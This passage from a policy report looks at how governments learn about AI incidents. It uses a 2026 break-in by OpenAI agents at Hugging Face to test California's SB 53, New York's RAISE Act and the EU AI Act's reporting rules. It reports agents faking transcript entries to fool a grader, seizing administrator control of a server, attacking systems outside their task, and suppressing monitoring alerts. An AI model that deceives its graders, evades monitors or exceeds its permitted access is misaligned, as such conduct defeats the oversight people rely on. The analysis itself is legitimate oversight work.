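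This difference matters to an official choosing a remedy. If the agents were trying to get answers, OpenAI could reduce the risk by keeping answers out of reach and removing impossible tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from this group. If the agents were trying to deceive a grader, officials also have to worry about the records they would base any decision on. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning was about fooling the grader, never people. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two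 statements may refer to different logs, and nobody outside OpenAI would have known to ask about this without the second report.

### What a day was enough for

OpenAI published a notice on 21 July, a day after it traced the attack. The company named the victim and GPT-5.6 Sol, mentioned a second "pre-release" model, and explained that the agents had reached the internet through an unknown flaw in third-party software. The notice gave an official enough information to ask OpenAI what else the two models were doing, but it could not warn other users of the software because OpenAI did not name the software until 28 July.

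The notice omitted two of the fields that help officials sort incidents: when OpenAI first knew of a problem, and whether the models were still running. Readers learned about the alerts of 27 June and 5 July only much later. OpenAI stopped training and using the internal model on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that staff had overlooked. On 21 July, OpenAI could have told officials in one sentence that parts of the model family were still in use.

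Other fields were incomplete or misleading at first, and OpenAI amended them within a week. On 28 July it explained that the "pre-release" model was a research prototype that it had never planned to release. It also disclosed that agents had entered four accounts on four other services during the attack. On 21 July it had not yet found every affected account, but it could have said that it was still looking.

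One of the amendments was accurate but could easily mislead. On 28 July, OpenAI wrote that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. In August, it reported that a different internal model, from the same family as its next model, Astra, had regained administrator control of an OpenAI server on 19 July. Both statements can be true because the takeover happened on OpenAI's own systems, but an official who read only the first would have had little reason to ask about Astra. A reporting form should therefore cover every model that has behaved this way, on any system.

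### What took weeks

A first notice could not have included the count of agents, the motive or the faked records. Wijk and colleagues reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and published 28 days later. They spent six days on the premises over three visits and used about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (pieces of words), far more than three people could read.

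Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Its summaries often favored the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers say they cannot rule out that the model misled them on purpose. They checked samples by hand but had to trust it for much of the rest. A regulator with the same logs and deadline would have little choice but to rely on a model too, preferably one from another developer.

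During the two-day first visit, the investigators received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later supplied almost 1,200 more, with some overlap, and these covered nearly every agent that had used the board. The team used the extra transcripts to correct mistakes. For a while, they thought a name that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of a project, and they learned only on the third visit that it belonged to an agent that was assigning work to many of the others. If an official had demanded a detailed report after a week, the report would have been worse.

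More time would not have removed the limits on the investigators' scope. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. Casar objected that hand-picked investigators with six days of supervised access were no substitute for releasing the logs, and that they could not examine the message boards of May or the takeover of OpenAI's own servers after 13 July. At least as important to a government, no outsider has published an examination of why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, the point at which the reporting chain failed. OpenAI says it is still reviewing this.

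### Evaluators who stay

The METR team arrived nine days after OpenAI had identified the culprit. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI matched the pledge. An embedded evaluator could be present when the first alert comes in, somewhat like the resident inspector at a nuclear plant. At OpenAI that might have been 27 June, two weeks before the attack.

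An evaluator's presence alone would not have helped, since OpenAI's own responders saw that alert and let the test continue. The evaluator would have needed access to both the models and security alerts, and permission to tell someone outside without asking OpenAI first. METR and Redwood had no such permission. They gave OpenAI a private report, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version except the general scope and terms of their work. If OpenAI removed something important and would not let them describe the gap, they could say so at the top of the report. No government was a party to the agreement. Under the Australian committee's proposal, by contrast, the experts would be there to report safety findings and incidents.

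An evaluator who can report freely also makes hiding an event less profitable. In the earlier example, the penalty had to exceed $200 million because the chance of discovery was 1 per cent. If an evaluator raised that chance to 25 per cent, a penalty just above $8 million would be enough.

The main objection is that such evaluators depend on their host. Wijk and colleagues are unusually open about this, writing that a critical report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They say this concern affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment apart from the computing credits. An evaluator who works at the company for years, and whose employer hopes to keep the arrangement, would probably feel this pressure more than a visitor. A legal right of entry would reduce it, because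 the company could no longer respond to an unwelcome report by withdrawing the invitation.

Outside investigators can also have only limited access. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to have the access needed to run the models and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In the Hugging Face case, METR could not run the main model or analyse its training data. OpenAI had cut off access to the model, even for its own researchers, and the agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

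Confidentiality is harder to settle because some of it is reasonable. The logs contain working attack methods and other people's passwords, and Hugging Face was glad that its attack data never left its own computers. But OpenAI also cited intellectual property when it withheld details of the main model's training and limited the published report to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The private version has more than 100. Fortune (2026) reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release redacted records of the agents' activity. An official or evaluator with a duty of secrecy could read the full records without making them public, so trade secrets would be a weak reason to refuse them access.

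Embedded evaluators could also learn about incidents from staff. In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents targeted a German wiki, and OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. According to Fortune, unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Employees might tell an embedded evaluator about such an incident much earlier than they would tell a journalist, but probably not if the same executives could edit the evaluator's report.

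## Incident reports and risk summaries under California's SB 53

California already had a law on reporting AI incidents when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, and OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. His office receives the reports, so its interpretation of the law probably determines what companies report. The statute's wording mostly supports his interpretation, although one clause is open to dispute.

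### Whom the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, and it must report critical safety incidents from then on.

A company has heavier duties if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, comply with that framework, and send summaries of the risks from its internal use of models to the state. Only companies of this size face the law's civil penalties (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A start-up that trains a frontier model while it has little revenue must still report an incident,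 but it can't be fined under SB 53 for failing to do so.

Outsiders can't easily tell which companies are above the computing threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* states that no current model meets it. Other estimates put some models above it, and developers seldom publish the computing totals needed to check. The legislature seems to have foreseen this problem, because it requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and consider whether people outside a company can verify that the law applies to that company.

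### Testing the trigger on two break-ins

The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, a term that covers four kinds of event. The definition relies on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

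| Kind of critical safety incident | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury | No. The agent entered a statistics website, and nobody was hurt | No. Nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No. The damage was tiny | No. An unsupervised cyberattack is the right kind of conduct, but the damage was far too small |
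| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI had arguably lost control, but without injury | No, for the same reason |
| Deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably not. The agent got past the website's refusals, and nothing published suggests that it deceived OpenAI | Arguable |

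The Medicare breach was therefore almost certainly not reportable. Whether the Hugging Face case was reportable depends on the deception clause, the only one that can apply before anyone is harmed.

The clause may cover the entries that agents faked in their transcripts to fool OpenAI's automated grader. The agents expected the grader to catch them cheating, which is close to what a monitor does, although OpenAI could argue that a grader only marks tests. The exemption for evaluations designed to provoke deception probably does not apply, because ExploitGym was an evaluation of hacking ability and OpenAI had not designed it for that purpose. Mission Local, however, describes the law as covering only incidents outside an evaluation. If the state reads the exemption that broadly, a developer could exempt much of what its models do before release.

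The last requirement, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy, and a careful lawyer could argue either side. The fakes were small and obvious, which helps OpenAI, but hundreds of agents joined an attack that many of them recognised as out of scope.

Snow answered on 10 August, 16 days before METR and Redwood's investigators published their findings about the fakes. Unless OpenAI had already told the state privately, his office judged the case without the evidence most relevant to the deception clause.

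A more recent disclosure may fit the clause better. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is suing OpenAI and cites its early October statement that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An agent that hides alerts from its developer comes close to the statutory wording. The state would still have to show that catastrophic risk had increased and that the agent used deception, since a model could also switch off a monitor openly. The public cannot check whether OpenAI reported the matter to the Office of Emergency Services, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

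### Is the bar too high?

An earlier draft of SB 53 set a lower threshold for reporting. Legislators responded to the bill's opponents by limiting some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm", according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing shortly before the bill became law. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local he believes the Hugging Face attack would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since changed its position on regulation somewhat. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reports that the company wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents against third parties. Such monitoring would improve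 detection, the step that took longest in the Medicare case.

The Office of Emergency Services defends the high bar. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Besides burying officials in trivial reports, a low bar could lead companies that must report constantly to fill in the form without thinking. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that SB 53's reporting duties could become a mere administrative formality even as they stand. There is also a case for not fixing the rules too early. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while late ones leave society exposed. (One contributor to the Carnegie report now works at the Office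 of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic.)

The dilemma is a better reason for light duties on how companies build models than for a high reporting threshold, because incident reports provide the evidence that legislators lack.

Whether officials would receive too many reports depends on what companies must report. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, and OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of possible intrusions. If California required a short notice whenever an agent entered an outside system without permission, and each took half an hour to read, one official could read 100 notices in 50 hours, or a little over a working week. The number will grow as companies run more agents, but it would have to grow a great deal before officials could not keep up. A duty to report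 every instance of misaligned behaviour in billions of runs would be much more likely to produce more reports than officials could read.

Even that trigger would have missed the most useful warning before the Hugging Face attack, the apparent takeover of OpenAI's own server on 5 July. No one outside OpenAI had been harmed yet, so the event was a near miss, and SB 53 has no category for near misses. To cover it, the trigger would have to include an agent gaining administrator-level control of any computer without permission, including its developer's.

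### Fifteen days and a short form

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, counted from the day the developer discovers it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must warn an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it works best when harm has begun and more is coming. Suppose a developer finds an agent inside a hospital's network, where it could switch off equipment but hasn't yet hurt anyone. Unless the agent also deceived its developer, the event is probably not a critical safety incident, so SB 53 sets no deadline for reporting it.

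The state's form must have fields for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The internal-use field is useful because an official might otherwise assume that a public product was responsible. But the statute does not require fields for which model acted, whether the activity continues, whose systems it involved, or when the developer first knew. A developer might include some of this in its description. Without the date of discovery, though, the Office of Emergency Services can't tell whether the company met the 15-day limit. The office designs the form and could add these fields without a new law.

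SB 53 lets developers amend a report when they learn more, so they can send a quick first notice and correct it later, as Wei and Heim recommend. However, it does not require corrections, and an official who receives a vague notice on day 15 has no power under SB 53 to demand a better one.

Reports may also go no further than California's government. The office and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The list does not include foreign governments or victims. Had the Medicare breach been reportable, OpenAI would have had to report it to California by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. Australia would have benefited only if California had told the US federal government, which had then told the Australian government.

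### Models that stay inside the company

For most new models, the main public document is a transparency report, which developers often publish as part of a longer "system card". Under SB 53, a developer must publish the report by the time it deploys the model, which means making the model available to a third party. Giving an outside tester access doesn't count as deployment. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release, so its developer did not have to publish a transparency report for it.

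SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. The law doesn't specify which tests an assessment must use. According to the committee's analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments themselves public. The final law instead gives the state confidential summaries, which only staff with a specific need may read.

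An account of how an internal model escapes supervision could help an attacker, which is a good reason to restrict access. But confidentiality also excludes outside readers who might notice that a summary left something out.

The summaries could contain much more, such as the test data that Kwon and Casper find missing and the inventory of internal models that Charnock and colleagues propose.

Such an inventory would have been useful on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI system had attacked it. An office with an up-to-date inventory from every large developer could have looked for persistent models that were running hacking exercises without their usual safeguards. It might have had only a few companies to call, and could have called them four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. The inventory's scope would also have mattered, because GPT-5.6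 Sol took part in the attack but was already public. Charnock and colleagues' definition of internal deployment could include it, but Kwon and Casper's would not.

### Information the state needs before it can ask for information

To enforce the reporting duty, California has to show that an incident qualified. The proof is often in the developer's logs, especially under the deception clause, where those logs may be the only record of what a model did to its monitor. But SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand them. The state therefore cannot get the information it needs to establish jurisdiction until it has jurisdiction.

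Before the law took effect, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that SB 53 offers no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on the media, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Mission Local reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

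Attorney General Bonta also has powers outside SB 53. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September, as part of a wider inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents, and sued the company on 16 November. The claims described in press accounts rest on the general laws of public nuisance and unfair competition, not on a failure to report an incident. His office said that OpenAI had still not answered its detailed questions and that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg". OpenAI told CBS News that it had engaged constructively with his office and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major lab has found.

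The lawsuit came four months after the attack, and the state still did not have the answers it wanted. Bonta knew where to start because OpenAI and Hugging Face had both published accounts of the attack. An incident that neither had mentioned would have been much harder for him to investigate.

SB 53 also requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework, which must explain how the company responds to critical safety incidents and how it manages the risk that an internal model gets around oversight. Restarting the tests two days after a suspected server takeover might breach such a framework even if the takeover was not reportable. But companies write their own frameworks, and a cautious lawyer will advise them to make few commitments.

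The penalty is also small. Under SB 53 a court can impose at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can bring the case. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the committee's analysis. In the earlier example, hiding an event was worth $2 million to the company. With a $1 million penalty, the company would still profit from hiding the event even if discovery were certain, provided it kept the benefit and faced no other consequence. In practice, it would face other consequences. A misleading statement about catastrophic risk can be a separate violation, and in the present lawsuit Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from what he calls its risky practices.

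### Employees who know and dare

An employee can get around the circular problem by taking evidence to the state. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures each quarter with directors and officers, though they need not share them with an officer whom the employee accuses.

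Employees can enforce these rights themselves by suing for retaliation, whereas only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's other duties, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). If an employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court may order the company to pay a successful employee's legal fees.

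These protections are strong but cover a fairly narrow group. An engineer who maintains servers and happens to see an AI agent where it shouldn't be may not count as a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a suspected violation of any law, but not necessarily for reporting a danger that involves no violation. Legislators also removed contractors from SB 53's protections before passing the bill.

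The law's high threshold limits what employees can safely disclose. Some of OpenAI's employees said they had known about the incident at the German wiki for weeks. Mission Local writes that SB 53 did not cover the incident, so OpenAI broke no reporting duty by keeping it from the state. To be protected, an employee who went to the attorney general would have needed reasonable cause to believe that a hijacked website revealed a specific danger on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Few people would want to risk their career on that argument. SB 53 also does not protect disclosures to journalists.

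Protection against retaliation also helps only when employees recognise a danger. The OpenAI responders who let the tests continue after the alert of 27 June did not recognise one, so such protection would not have led them to call the attorney general.

### New York, Illinois and California's next version

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* says that both states now have laws like California's, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, along with SB 53, among state measures that centre on published safety frameworks. New York's reporting rule differs from California's most clearly in how quickly developers must report.

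| Measure | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, any appropriate authority | Not required |
| RAISE Act | In the bill of September 2025, hacking with potential harm as well as actual harm | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | New York State | Not required |
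| California's November 2026 recommendations | More kinds of safety incident | 48 hours | State agencies | Required, by licensed verifiers |

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) drew the contrast between actual and potential harm before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, and the Act's final text may be closer to California's law.

California's Government Operations Agency published the state's recommendations in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 16 November, with help from the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Newsom had ordered the recommendations in September and asked specifically how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". They are not binding unless the legislature acts. The legislature returns on 7 December, and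 governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

The wider trigger would probably make more difference than the shorter deadline. OpenAI published its first notice about Hugging Face one day after it traced the attack, so a 48-hour limit starting from that discovery would have changed nothing. If the trigger also covered the takeover of OpenAI's own server, the company would have had to report by 7 July, the day the tests resumed. In the Medicare case, a 48-hour limit would have required a report by 14 August, 27 days before OpenAI's email, though the report would still have gone to California.

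The recommendations would also give the state a source of information besides the developer. California already has two laws on outside checks, but neither requires developers to hire a verifier or auditor. According to Random Lengths News, SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Under the November proposals, large developers would have to undergo continuing checks by licensed verifiers, who would have sufficient access to the models and would give state regulators unredacted findings. By contrast, no regulator had a right to see METR and Redwood's private report on the Hugging Face attack.

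A verifier that depends on the developer for work may still be reluctant to offend it. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, CalMatters reports. The panel suggests that the state consider having the state itself assign evaluations to auditors. The state could also revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence or lacked expertise.

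Other proposals would fill gaps in SB 53. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. Former employees may find it easier to speak because they have already left. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would at least show the state where internal deployment is growing. Officials could order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, and the developer could challenge the order in court. If nobody outside the company had used the model, that evidence would have to come from the developer, an employee or a verifier.

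A federal rule could mean that California receives fewer reports. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting standard as a substitute if that standard is at least roughly as strict. The federal standard does not have to require any report to the state, so a developer that chose this option could comply with California law by reporting only to the federal government.

From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, which will give the public its first official figures. The report will contain only anonymised totals and omit anything that could compromise trade secrets or security. The attorney general must publish a similar report on disclosures by employees. If the number of incidents is zero, readers will not be able to tell whether nothing dangerous happened, companies failed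 to report incidents, or events like the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold. The office could make the number much more useful by also publishing how many reports it received from the public and how many developer reports it judged not to qualify.

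## Staged reports and information requests in the European Union

California lets a developer amend a vague first notice but can't force it to. The European Union has a timetable for amendments. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). They report to the AI Office, which supervises these models and is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, sets the deadlines in days. The Code is voluntary, and a developer can follow it to show that it complies with the Act.

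The reporting duty covers models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Code's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but they warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years (statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the Code's safety text).

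### From the first report to the last

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a developer that follows the Code sends a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on how severe the incident is. The two-day limit applies to incidents that affect critical infrastructure. The developer then sends an update every four weeks until the incident is over, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must cover the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's part in them, the root cause and the corrective action. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes a template with fields for this information, which developers have been able to use since November 2025.

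In an invented case, a water company uses an AI agent to cut its electricity bill. On 1 March the agent runs several pumps until they burn out, and a town of 40,000 people loses its water. The company blames a faulty controller. On 11 March it sends its logs to the agent's developer, whose staff see that the agent had got around a limit on pump speed. That day counts as day 0, and the developer has to send its first report by day 2 and updates by days 30 and 58. On day 75 the developer finishes replacing the model for every customer, which ends the incident, and the final report is due by day 135.

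| Required content | Day 2 (13 March) | Day 30 (10 April) | Day 135 (24 July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Pumps failed on 1 March; the developer learned of its model's part on 11 March | The agent first exceeded the limit on 20 February | Complete, up to the replacement of the model on 25 May |
| Harm | A town without water for two days | Damage of €3 million; a second waterworks had a near miss | Final cost; nobody fell ill |
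| Chain of events | The agent changed pump settings; nobody knows how it got permission | It found a maintenance password in a manual and used it | Confirmed by repeating the events in a test |
| The model's part | Name and version | Its written reasoning shows that it knew of the limit | Two related models do the same in tests |
| Root cause | Unknown | Either the training or the customer's instructions | Training that rewarded the agent for getting past obstacles |
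| Correction | The agent is off at this waterworks but still runs at others | The developer has blocked commands to pumps everywhere | A retrained model, with test results |

On day 2 the AI Office could warn other waterworks, although it would not know why the agent had misbehaved. By day 30 it could judge whether blocking commands to pumps was enough. It would need the final report to decide whether the two related models were safe to leave in use.

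Staging gives officials a simple report and a detailed one on the same event. Under the Code, a developer has to report on time even if the cause is unknown, so it can't use OpenAI's excuse in the Medicare case, that it was still gathering facts. The required contents cover most of the fields an official needs to sort incidents, provided the timeline includes the day the developer first knew about the incident.

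### Where the timetable can fail

In the invented case, the developer met its first deadline, yet the AI Office heard nothing until 12 days after the pumps failed, because the clock started only when the developer learned that its model was involved. The Code also includes measures meant to shorten the delay before a developer learns of an incident. Signatories must watch media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents to them. They must also keep records before anything goes wrong, because information about an incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they hear of it. Good records revealed the Medicare breach about eight weeks late, but watching the news would not have revealed it because no outsider had noticed it.

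The deadline for the final report is just as uncertain, because the 60 days start when the incident counts as resolved. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI shut down the last overlooked version of the main model on 29 July. If that resolved the incident, the final report would have been due by 27 September. But OpenAI has said that it is still reviewing why its staff let the tests continue after the early alerts, which is a large part of the root cause. A developer still investigating the cause can submit an incomplete final report or treat the incident as open and keep sending updates. Keeping the incident open is probably better, since an official who receives a "final" report may stop asking questions. But this lets the developer postpone the full explanation for as long as the AI Office tolerates updates that list the cause as unknown.

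The Code also allows four weeks between updates, which is a long time in a crisis. OpenAI amended its first notice about Hugging Face within a week, but a developer could wait the full four weeks to report further victims and still comply with the Code. A short, separate deadline for reporting newly discovered victims would fix this.

Reporting also takes up the time of the engineers who understand a misbehaving agent, and they are usually the ones who have to stop it. A first report might take them an hour and a root cause analysis several weeks, so it makes sense to ask for the analysis later. But staging also creates more documents. An incident that stays open for ten weeks after the first report produces four: the first report, two updates and the final report. If OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations each concerned a separate serious incident lasting that long, the AI Office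 would receive more than 400 documents from one company. One report for each cause, with a list of victims attached, would be much easier to write and to read. The Code's drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and they complained that its people constantly had urgent deadlines.

### Who has to report, and about which models

By the spring of 2026, 29 organisations had signed the Code, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to the news site Arab48. A developer that has not signed still has the duty in the Act and must comply with it in some other way, as Mätzler points out in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But it has not agreed to report within a set number of days, so if it reported a serious incident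 after three weeks, it could argue that the delay was not "undue", which a signatory could hardly do. If a developer put a model on the market before the duties began in August 2025, it generally has until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The hardest cases are models that never reach the market. The Code requires reporting throughout a model's life, so Kwon and Casper expect the AI Office to hear of a serious cybersecurity breach even if the developer never releases the model responsible. But the Code applies only to models that the Act covers, and as Zhang Ying (2026) stresses in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Kwon and Casper, however, point to a recital in the Act under which a model should count as being on the market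 if its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system to use. The Act's definition of putting a system to use includes the developer's own use. On this reading, the Act covers an internal model that writes the company's code every day, but probably not a research model that only takes tests, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

A Commission official said it would not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contest this. Even if the official is right, the AI Office would have had no right to the most useful warning before the attack, the agents' apparent takeover of OpenAI's own server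 on 5 July, because it affected nobody in the EU. The Commission may have a simpler argument with GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack and was already public, so an exemption for research before release is hard to apply to it.

### Questions from Brussels

The AI Office can also request information from developers, but until August 2026 it depended on their voluntary cooperation. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in May OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no access. Voluntary cooperation did bring early notice that summer. CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems* quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their agents' attacks before the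 incidents became public. If so, OpenAI probably told the Commission within about a day of tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, since it announced this publicly the day after it traced the attack.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can request documents and other information from a model's provider, evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient, demand corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model in the EU. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, including for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer.

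For a company with $20 billion in yearly sales, 3 per cent is $600 million. That is well above the $200 million needed to make honesty financially worthwhile in the earlier example of an event hidden inside the company. California's maximum of $1 million is far below that threshold. It is uncertain whether the Commission would impose the maximum, especially as the US president accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms.

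The first requests went out in late August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates them to 24 August; Mondaq gives 29 August, the day Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed them, according to Zhang. One set asked about security, independent outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models once they are on the market. Another asked more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data about those summaries and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission did not name the recipients, and that it left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them. In October Virkkunen told dpa that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

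Whether the letters were binding is less clear than most press accounts suggest. The dpa report calls them binding, but Mätzler quotes their title as "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that a company may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system, but may not mislead if it chooses to reply. For general-purpose models, companies can also be fined for ignoring a request, so the letters may have been more binding than their title suggests.

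On 9 November Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had replied and that the AI Office was analysing the answers. She had also sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions the previous Friday, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the Commission's questions about the incidents to October. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was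 assessing their replies. The Commission has not announced a finding of a breach or a fine.

### Asking about the right thing

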